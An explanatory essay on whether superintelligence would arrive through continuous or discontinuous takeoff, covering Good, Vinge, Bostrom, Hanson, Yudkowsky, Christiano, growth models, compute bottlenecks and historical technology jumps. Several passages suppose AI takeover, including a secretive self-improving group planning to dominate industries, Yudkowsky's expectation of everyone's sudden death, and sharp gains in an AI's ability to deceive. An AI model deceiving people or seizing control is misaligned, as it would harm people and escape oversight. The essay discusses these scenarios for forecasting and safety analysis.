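# Continuous versus discontinuous takeoff: could a superintelligence arrive gradually and change only background rules such as death and disease?

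## What would it mean for a superintelligence to arrive gradually?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and researchers have long disagreed about whether it would be continuous or discontinuous. In a discontinuous takeoff, a new system lands far above anything the earlier trend predicted. In a continuous takeoff, ability rises in small steps, without a large break from the trend. How suddenly superintelligence arrives is a separate question from how much of ordinary life survives it, although the familiar picture assumes both a jump and the end of ordinary life. Someone could consistently expect breakfast, marriage and local politics to survive a jump, or to disappear by the end of a smooth rise.

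### Good's argument and Vinge's singularity

The core idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

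Good's premises don't specify how long each redesign takes, so they are consistent with both fast and slow progress. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to two years. In theory, infinitely many generations fit within that time, though physical limits would intervene. If instead the easy improvements go first, so that each redesign takes twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns take 1,023 years.

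Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and predicted an abrupt change. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the human brain. He argued for a fast transition mainly by analogy. Animals adapt about as quickly as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would outpace humans by a comparable margin.

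Vinge wrote that from the human point of view this would be "a throwing away of all the previous rules", possibly in an instant. He called it the Singularity. John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, in a conversation recorded by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, about ever-accelerating technology and a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman minds as the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without them people would get only a glut of technical riches that they would never properly absorb.

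### Three claims in one word

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) explains that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one point. To examine Vinge's concept more closely, he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate on a mailing list followed.

One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, observed that people were using "the singularity" for at least three different things. He gave each a name:

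- **Verticality:** technological progress becomes so fast that its curve on a graph stands almost upright.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates an artificial intellect beyond the human level.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point beyond which people today can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Superintelligence, steep growth and unpredictability need not occur together. A superintelligence that was expensive to run and slow to deploy might barely change the growth curve. A society might also change over centuries until its ancestors could not have understood it, without growth ever becoming steep. Bostrom asked whether, if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability did not, people should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been mistaken about its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth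 settling so that people would stop talking past each other.

In his replies, Vinge gave some ground. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that the progress that follows would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He considered what Bostrom called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and general relativity to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed, which did not require anything to become infinite. On Unpredictability, he kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it and that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible to him.

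Anyone who says that daily life would remain recognisable after a superintelligence is making the sort of forecast that Unpredictability rules out, so it matters a good deal whether Unpredictability holds. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction of a related claim, that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which the definition of superintelligence excludes. Yampolskiy is explicit that the proof covers specific actions and not outcomes. The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its individual moves, but they correctly foresaw that it would try to win.

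In a 1998 comment on outcomes, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and expected competing superintelligences to obey some economic logic. Above all, he thought a superintelligence's values would shape the world that followed, so people who knew what its creators valued could say something about that world. He also pointed out that if the outcome were totally unpredictable, nobody could try to make the transition go well, because nobody could know what any present action would lead to. These arguments don't show that daily life would stay familiar, and such rapid expansion through space hardly suggests it would, but they do mean that the possibility is open to argument.

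### Why continuity is not slowness

Continuity concerns how large the steps are compared with the earlier trend. Takeoff speed concerns how long the whole takeoff lasts in calendar time. Writers have often used "slow takeoff" for both, which has caused much confusion.

Continuous growth can still be fast. A quantity that doubles every month rises only about 2.3% a day, so a daily chart shows no jump, but after a year it has grown 4,096-fold. A takeoff that includes a sudden jump can also be slow. If a quantity grows by 2% a year, increases tenfold in a day, and then returns to 2% a year, the jump equals about 116 years of progress at the earlier rate, which is a discontinuity by any standard. But if the machines were still well short of superintelligence after such a jump, the rest of the takeoff could last for decades.

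Scott Alexander's essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Spread evenly, that increase would be a little over two percentage points a month, with no jump. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly claims that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. That tenfold acceleration could also be continuous.

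The mathematics allows even stranger cases. Anders Sandberg, surveying formal models of the singularity, notes that Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model, and that the exact form of the feedback decides whether progress merely accelerates or runs off to infinity at a definite date. A common way to write the feedback is

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = gX^{\varphi}$$

where X is the stock of knowledge, g sets the pace and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. With φ equal to 1, the result is ordinary exponential growth. With φ above 1, X becomes infinite in finite time. Set φ to 2, start X at 1 and let it grow at first by 3% a year. It takes 30 years to reach 10, three more years to reach 100, and another four months to reach infinity. The curve has no step in it anywhere before the end. Real quantities do not become infinite, of course, and Sandberg cites the view that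 such a point signals an abrupt change of regime, at which the equation stops applying.

A smooth takeoff can be fast or slow, as one of the models in the survey shows. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described a research community made up of people and AI systems. As the community grows, the price of computing power falls faster, and cheaper computing power buys more AI systems to do research. If yearly spending would buy the equivalent of one whole extra research community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity between four and five years after machines reach roughly human ability. With a hundredth of that spending, the same equations still give a smooth curve, but it takes more than 21 years.

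Much of the 1998 mailing-list debate was about speed. In his post *Singularity*, Hanson wrote that Vinge's view differed from the widely accepted one in timing, since most people would grant that the changes Vinge predicted are possible over a billion years, while Vinge expected them within a few years. Hanson added that Vinge's willingness to consider a slower transition was no substitute for an analysis supporting a fast one.

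### Christiano's test

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his categories are slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The group also gives a different definition from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. He added the condition that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

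Steady growth that doubles output in T years has an annual rate of 2^(1/T) − 1, which gives these figures:

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| about 23 years (roughly today's pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world economy grows at about six times its present rate, and then faster. Growth of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in successive years, followed by a year of 100%, would count as slow, while several years at 3% followed by a year of 100% would count as fast. In effect, takeoff is slow if weaker AI has already transformed the economy by the time the most powerful kind appears, and Christiano expected that it would.

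Anyone could check this definition against published statistics, but its weakness is that output can jump when the technology does not. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI may improve steadily yet have no major effect on the economy until it is just about to transform it. As a hypothetical example, if AI accounted for 0.02% of world output and grew exactly tenfold every year, while everything else grew by 3%, total output would rise by about 3%, 5%, 20% and 142% in four successive years. Christiano's test would class this as a fast takeoff, although the AI sector grew at a constant rate throughout.

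### Abilities, effects and experience

That example separates the first two of three things that "gradual" could describe. The first is the machines' abilities, which tests and benchmarks try to measure. The second is the effects on the world, including output, employment, death rates and the balance of military power. The third is the experience of ordinary people, including what they notice and whether the plans they made last year still make sense. Continuity in one does not guarantee continuity in the others.

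An AI's abilities and its effects on people's lives can change at different speeds. Suppose a laboratory's system goes overnight from mediocre to far beyond human level in biology. If treatments then need trials, factories and clinics, death rates might fall over fifteen years, and most people would first hear of the change from a doctor. Or suppose AI gets a few percent better at accounting every month until it becomes cheaper than a firm's accountants, and the firm closes the whole department in one day. The change would be abrupt for the accountants even though the AI's abilities rose smoothly.

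Formal definitions of the singularity mix these levels too. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* follows earlier work in dividing the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity may be a property of the machines, such as their intelligence, and it may grow smoothly throughout. The discontinuity is in human history, meaning in effects and experience. Max More, another of the 1998 commenters, accepted that machines would reach human level but doubted that everything else would change within weeks.

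Vinge imagined all the previous rules being thrown away at once. A narrower possibility is that only background rules change. These are the stable conditions of life that hold for everyone and that people plan around, such as gravity or ageing. In this scenario a superintelligence arrives, perhaps suddenly, and uses its power mainly to end disease and death. People go on working, raising children, arguing with their neighbours and living much as before.

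The scenario is a claim about what people would experience. It requires the effects to stay narrow, at least where people live, but the machines' abilities could have risen smoothly or jumped. Vinge allowed for something close to this in his 1998 replies, where he wrote that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature.

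## Could machine intelligence pass the human level without a jump?

Whether machines pass the human level smoothly depends largely on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. The feedback equation given earlier for knowledge also works as a model of the machines themselves:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^{p}$$

Here I is the intelligence of the best AI system, k sets the pace, and p measures how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. As with knowledge, intelligence grows exponentially when p is exactly 1 and reaches infinity on a definite date when p is above 1. When p is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

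Suppose I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year. Intelligence then grows at an initial rate of 10% a year whatever p is, but the paths soon separate:

| p | Intelligence after t years | Reaches 10 after | Reaches 100 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 43 years | 180 years |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 23 years | 46 years |
| 2 | 1 / (1 − 0.1t) | 9 years | 9.9 years |

If p = 2 and people stand at 10 on this scale, the machines take eight years to reach half the human level, one more year to match it, and less than eleven months after that to reach ten times the human level. The next tenfold gain takes 33 days. The equation reaches infinity two years after the machines reach half the human level, but the curve has no jump before then. The machines improve by about 0.3% on the day they overtake people, and by less than 3% a day at ten times the human level.

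Any scale of intelligence is invented, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Whether progress is speeding up can therefore depend on the scale used, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period.

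Real AI systems don't improve at every instant, because someone has to design, train and deploy each new one. Ord adds the time this takes, which he calls the generation time, to the equation and proves that nothing can reach infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. But long generations make progress happen in steps. In the p = 2 example with one-year generations, each adding a tenth of the square of the current level, the machines are only at 6 when the smooth curve would have reached infinity. Over the next five years they go to 10, 20, 58, 398 and about 16,000.

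That last step is a 41-fold increase in a single release. It follows the trend, and anyone who had plotted the earlier releases could have predicted it, but no slightly weaker system comes before it. Ord finds a less extreme path plausible, in which AI research speeds up as machines replace human researchers, settles into faster but steady exponential growth once the generation time stops falling, and eventually levels off.

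### What a discontinuity would require

A feedback loop in which AI improves itself might make progress very fast, but it doesn't explain why progress would jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that a jump also requires self-improvement to go from impossible to possible at some particular level of ability. AI would improve at today's pace until it reached that level, and then each improvement would help it make the next.

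Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued for such a threshold, and his favourite comparison is a nuclear chain reaction. A reactor's behaviour depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission triggers. At a factor of 0.999, a reaction fades to about one part in 22,000 of its starting strength after 10,000 generations. Raising the factor by 0.2%, to 1.001, makes the reaction grow about 22,000-fold over the same period instead. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AI to behave similarly once it began to rewrite its own algorithms. The process would either die out because each improvement led to too few others, or run away. He thought it unlikely that diminishing returns would have exactly the strength needed for steady growth, a condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

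Within the equation above, he is right that steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1. But a p above 1 still gives a curve that bends upwards rather than a jump. The chain reaction needn't come as a surprise either. If an outside source keeps feeding neutrons into a reactor whose factor m is below 1, each neutron it supplies leads to a total of 1/(1 − m) neutrons. That is 2 at a factor of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. In AI, human researchers are the outside source. If the factor rose gradually, they would see their work produce ten times the progress it would alone, and then a hundred times, before the process could sustain itself without them. A sudden takeoff requires one new system to raise the factor from well below 1 to well above it.

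Scott Alexander raised another weakness of the analogy in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Discoveries don't get lost the way neutrons do, so any AI that can reliably improve itself is past the threshold in some sense. Alexander imagined Elon Musk replacing his brain with an editable computer of equal ability and taking a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The next change might take longer because he has already made the easiest one, or less time because he is now slightly smarter. This is the question of whether p is above or below 1, and the answer determines how the curve bends but doesn't create a jump in it.

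Yudkowsky's other main evidence is human evolution. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. That change was also quick by evolutionary standards, since humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. If moving from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI took the same share of AI's history, it would take about a year.

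Yudkowsky concludes that a design can be nearly useless for technology because it lacks one ingredient, then become general once it gains it. He thinks some inventions work this way too. On his account, the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, and they didn't do it by putting larger wings on a failed one. The first transformative AI might similarly come from one missing insight rather than from a larger version of an existing system.

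### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson argued against this picture in blog posts in 2008, which he and Yudkowsky collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools good at improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools improve one another in bursts, but he thought that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

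Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If self-improving tools could carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, his team had an excellent opportunity, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. He asked why a small team of AI minds should fare any better than UberTool.

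Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead. One was "lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Leaks make a large lead less likely because they let rivals copy the leader. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought this largely explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

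Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than people with tools. Yudkowsky thought that the human brain had driven all earlier progress while staying roughly constant, and that AI would change what was driving progress. Engelbart's failure is good evidence about tools that make people more productive, but it can't settle this disagreement because his tools didn't change his team's brains.

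### Christiano's weaker versions

When Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2021, his main opponent was Paul Christiano, whose test for a slow takeoff appeared earlier. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He argues that anyone who can build something impressive could have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that people would have paid for it. If a certain sum buys an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum should have bought one that could make enormous profits.

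He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement: AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean a month, or even an hour. He thereby accepts the order of events and disputes only the timing, so his reply supports a fast takeoff but not necessarily a discontinuous one. For a discontinuity, mediocre self-improvers would have to be useless or impossible to build.

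Alexander found a strict threshold hard to believe. He suspected that in many laboratories interns do much of the work but need a brilliant professor for the rest, so minds that can do only part of the research must be possible. As AI improves, the human labour needed for each breakthrough could fall gradually to a thousandth of an hour before it reached zero. Recent experience supports him. Anthropic reports that in March 2026 AI was doing 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with people giving only broad oversight, and that by August the figure had reached 26%. The rise is steep, but a system that does a quarter of the work is a partial researcher, which a strict threshold would rule out.

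Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so their brains could come close to having these abilities without the last small step ever evolving. AI developers do want those abilities and will take any easy step towards them as soon as they can. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from near zero to millions overnight, but only because the company had been so strangely negligent.

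Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains were general enough to build reactors. So some small changes in design must bring a very wide range of abilities at once, and AI researchers might come across one. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy, because developers now train AI directly for general usefulness. But they can't train for an ability if they haven't found its key ingredient, and we can't tell from the chimpanzee case whether AI still lacks such an ingredient.

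A jump could happen between systems rather than within one. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, says that people often misread him as claiming that a single AI will leap upwards while it learns. He expects different teams to build different kinds of system, some of which will learn along much steeper curves than anything before them. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose designers took apart the architecture of the earlier AlphaGo and rebuilt it instead of just training it more. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she had always used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the one before it. The exchange cleared up that misunderstanding, and people can check the record of new systems to see whether such jumps occur.

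### Why the arguments did not settle it

When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked directly in late 2021, they spent most of the conversation trying to find out where they disagreed. It was surprisingly difficult to find predictions about the next few years that would distinguish their views, because both expected steady growth at first. Christiano expected that growth to continue, while Yudkowsky expected it to end with everyone's sudden death.

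Three months later they settled on a bet about how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky thinking an early win somewhat more likely. AI systems did reach gold-medal scores in 2025, but one contest is weak evidence about superintelligence, and Alexander had suggested in advance that such a result should move people only slightly towards Yudkowsky's view.

Part of the trouble was that Yudkowsky and Christiano cared about different measures. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth is steady, and a historian could draw the curve afterwards. Yudkowsky argued that such curves are useless in advance if nobody knows where on them the important abilities appear. Christiano found this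 evasive. He offered to make gradualist predictions about money, jobs or any benchmark people could measure, and was sceptical of anyone who rejected those measures without proposing others. But nobody could tell from a good revenue forecast when an AI could first design a weapon, so Yudkowsky's objection would hold even if all of Christiano's forecasts were correct.

*Continuity Assumptions* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, contrasts a true step, which has no points in between, with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. Kulveit suspects that evidence has little to do with which picture a researcher favors. He thinks researchers acquire a taste for one or the other over a lifetime of doing mathematics and science, and that clever people can reinterpret almost any single observation to fit. He also notices that these assumptions tend to occur together.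 For example, someone who expects a sharp break in how general AI is will usually expect one in its ability to deceive, although neither implies the other.

A commenter asked Kulveit whether the distinction would matter if an AI went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit thought it would, because the developers could in principle stop the training partway. Another commenter suggested that a smooth change is equivalent to a jump if it happens faster than people can observe it and react. On that view, knowing that the change would be smooth isn't enough to tell whether people could respond in time.

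### Estimates for automated AI research

Since 2025 researchers have been trying to estimate the strength of the feedback directly. Much of this work concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms and training data while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. This mechanism is the one most likely to be fast, because a company can use better software almost at once, while better chips usually need new factories.

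The central quantity is r, the returns to research effort. A common model describes the growth of software quality, A, as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes the simple feedback model with p equal to 1 + λ − β, and p is above 1 exactly when r is.

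Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that their central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values at which progress would fade out.

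Averaging the central figures for the three areas, Chan and colleagues get a p of about 1.39, which would mean that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress then takes about five weeks. Taken literally, the equation would reach infinity less than two months later, so it must stop applying before then. While it applies, the takeoff would be both continuous and fast.

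In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden also allowed for physical limits on software and for researchers getting in one another's way. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

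Their caution seems right, because problems with the data could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill used a crude proxy for research effort, the number of people who had published papers in each area. They also had to use a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may have credited software with gains that came from hardware. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) finds that some earlier analyses assumed too little software progress, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. But it also finds that much of the measured progress may come from a handful of changes that help mainly at large scale, which would make an explosion harder to achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

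None of these models has a built-in jump, but most start from full automation, and a jump could occur on the way there. If machines did 90% of AI research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast. At 99% it would go a hundred times as fast, and automating the last 1% would remove the human limit. Automating the final few tasks could therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones, and the takeoff stays smooth only if machines master those final tasks one at a time.

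### The compute bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run the AI that produces them. A million artificial researchers sharing today's experimental computers might spend most of their time waiting. Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula in which two inputs can only partly replace each other:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

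Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and ρ measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this objection with ρ equal to −0.2. If K stays at 1, progress is about 2.8 times as fast with ten times the labour and about 24 times as fast with a million times the labour, and it can never be more than 32 times as fast, however much labour is added.

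A 32-fold acceleration would still be extraordinary. But near that ceiling, extra researchers would stop adding to the pace while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow again. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show that the outcome depends on whether labour and computing power can substitute for each other easily enough, with the dividing line at ρ = 0. Below that line, a software explosion can happen only if ideas help to produce more ideas so strongly that a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off alone.

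The available data don't settle whether AI research could lead to a software explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that an explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models and might get better at it.

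In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips can run a growing number of them. Chan and colleagues think this isn't enough by itself, because the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient. If experiments must keep up with those runs, the bottleneck remains. The better answer is that researchers might learn to use less computing power per discovery, by extrapolating from smaller tests or choosing methods that depend less on experiments.

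A milder bottleneck could also be decisive. If computing power contributes two-thirds of effective research effort and labour one-third, extra artificial researchers have only a third of the effect, and r falls from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate needs experiments more than it needs more modelling, and suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much their results suffer.

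### Thorstad's case against the whole hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback is strong enough for any of this. According to Riley Harris's summary of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad thinks people should consider a singularity unlikely unless better evidence appears. He expects AIs doing research to use up the easy discoveries, as human researchers do. He adds that the slowest component, such as computer memory, could hold back all the others, and that physical and financial limits will eventually constrain progress.

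His most concrete evidence concerns computer chips. Their capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping that pace took about 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the start. This seriously weakens one of Bostrom's arguments, in which he assumed that roughly constant effort had kept hardware improving.

The same figures show, however, that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about four doublings, and chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the period. That implies an r (doublings of capacity per doubling of effort) of about 5, far above the level needed for acceleration. Although ideas were getting harder to find, progress would still have sped up if every doubling of capacity had also doubled the research effort. The comparison is inexact because the effort figure includes spending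 on equipment as well as people.

Thorstad also cites research that found exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million-fold, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason not to treat computing power as a measure of intelligence. But Ord's point about Elo ratings applies to the finding of linear gains, because the same improvement at chess is linear on one scale and exponential on another.

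Thorstad's strongest objection may be to the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this with cases such as Alan Turing, whose advantage over the average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that a few such cases show at most that the rule holds at some levels of intelligence, while an intelligence explosion needs it to hold at every level along the way. Ord similarly argues from the mathematics that no measurement over a limited range can prove that growth will keep accelerating. The estimates of r share this weakness because they come from research by humans, whose intelligence is below the level in question.

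In the discussion under Harris's summary, critics answered that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most useful work and people can turn output into more AI. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad had presented diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt rather than a decisive obstacle, and had asked for a strong argument to overcome them. The recent estimates partly supply that argument, but two of the three intervals are still consistent with Thorstad being right. If he is, machines could still pass the human level, but their progress would already be slowing when they did.

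## What do past technologies and recent AI progress show?

Researchers at AI Impacts examined 38 trends in the history of technology to see how often progress jumps, including the height of the tallest structure, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the price of books (Katja Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Whenever a trend reached a new level, they extended its earlier course as a straight line or an exponential, depending on its shape, and measured how many years early the new level had come. If the height of the tallest building had been growing by a metre a year and then grew by 101 metres in one year, that would be a discontinuity of 100 years.

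Ten events clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. Another five put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. The team also counted 48 less convincing cases, in which the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for a jump to mean much. Six of the ten large jumps give an idea of the range:

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure 13 m | 62.5 m |
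| Paris Gun, 1918 | highest altitude about 1 mile | 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of the fastest liner | about 4 times as fast |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosives up to twice as effective as TNT | about 4,500 times |
| Intercontinental missile, late 1950s | Moscow to New York in 14 hours | 24 minutes |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | works below about 30 K | below about 90 K |

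Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective. If that growth was exponential, effectiveness doubled every 500 years, and explosives would have taken about 5,600 more years to match the first atomic bombs. If it was linear, they would have taken three million years.

Grace lists four features that might explain the jump. Fission was a new physical process that released far more energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building one on a huge scale, and the United States then spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) doing so. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether AI has a critical mass. But AI clearly lacks the bomb's late start, since companies have been trying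 to build general AI for years and have raised their spending along the way.

### Does the choice of metric decide the answer?

Jumps can also come from smooth progress that crosses a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner a few years later. It could fly only a few hundred feet, but even if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. Aeroplanes kept getting faster for another 16 years before they could cross the Atlantic, so all of that improvement entered the crossing-speed record at once in 1919. Grace thinks someone who had watched rockets gaining on aeroplanes could have predicted the missile jump in the same way.

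One objection to this is that the answer depends on the chosen metric. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power for their weight, but they weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge jump in speed for a 140-character message, but a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The answer also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships were growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically, which seems to fit better.

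One reply is that jumps were more common in features of particular products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, counting doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. The team found none in its three measures of overall value, although three is a very small sample. The Paris Gun shows why features might jump more often. It fired shells extraordinarily high, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels. Perhaps people could have built such a gun earlier but hadn't thought it worthwhile. This fits Christiano's argument that people seldom pass up gains that are both easy and valuable.

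This pattern has an important exception. The cost of an explosion may have been a reasonable measure of value to a mining company, but it was irrelevant to people in a city that a single aeroplane could now destroy. People who want to know whether AI progress will jump therefore have to say which consequence they care about and find a metric that tracks it. Penicillin, by contrast, transformed the treatment of syphilis, but the team found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, which fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been widely available.

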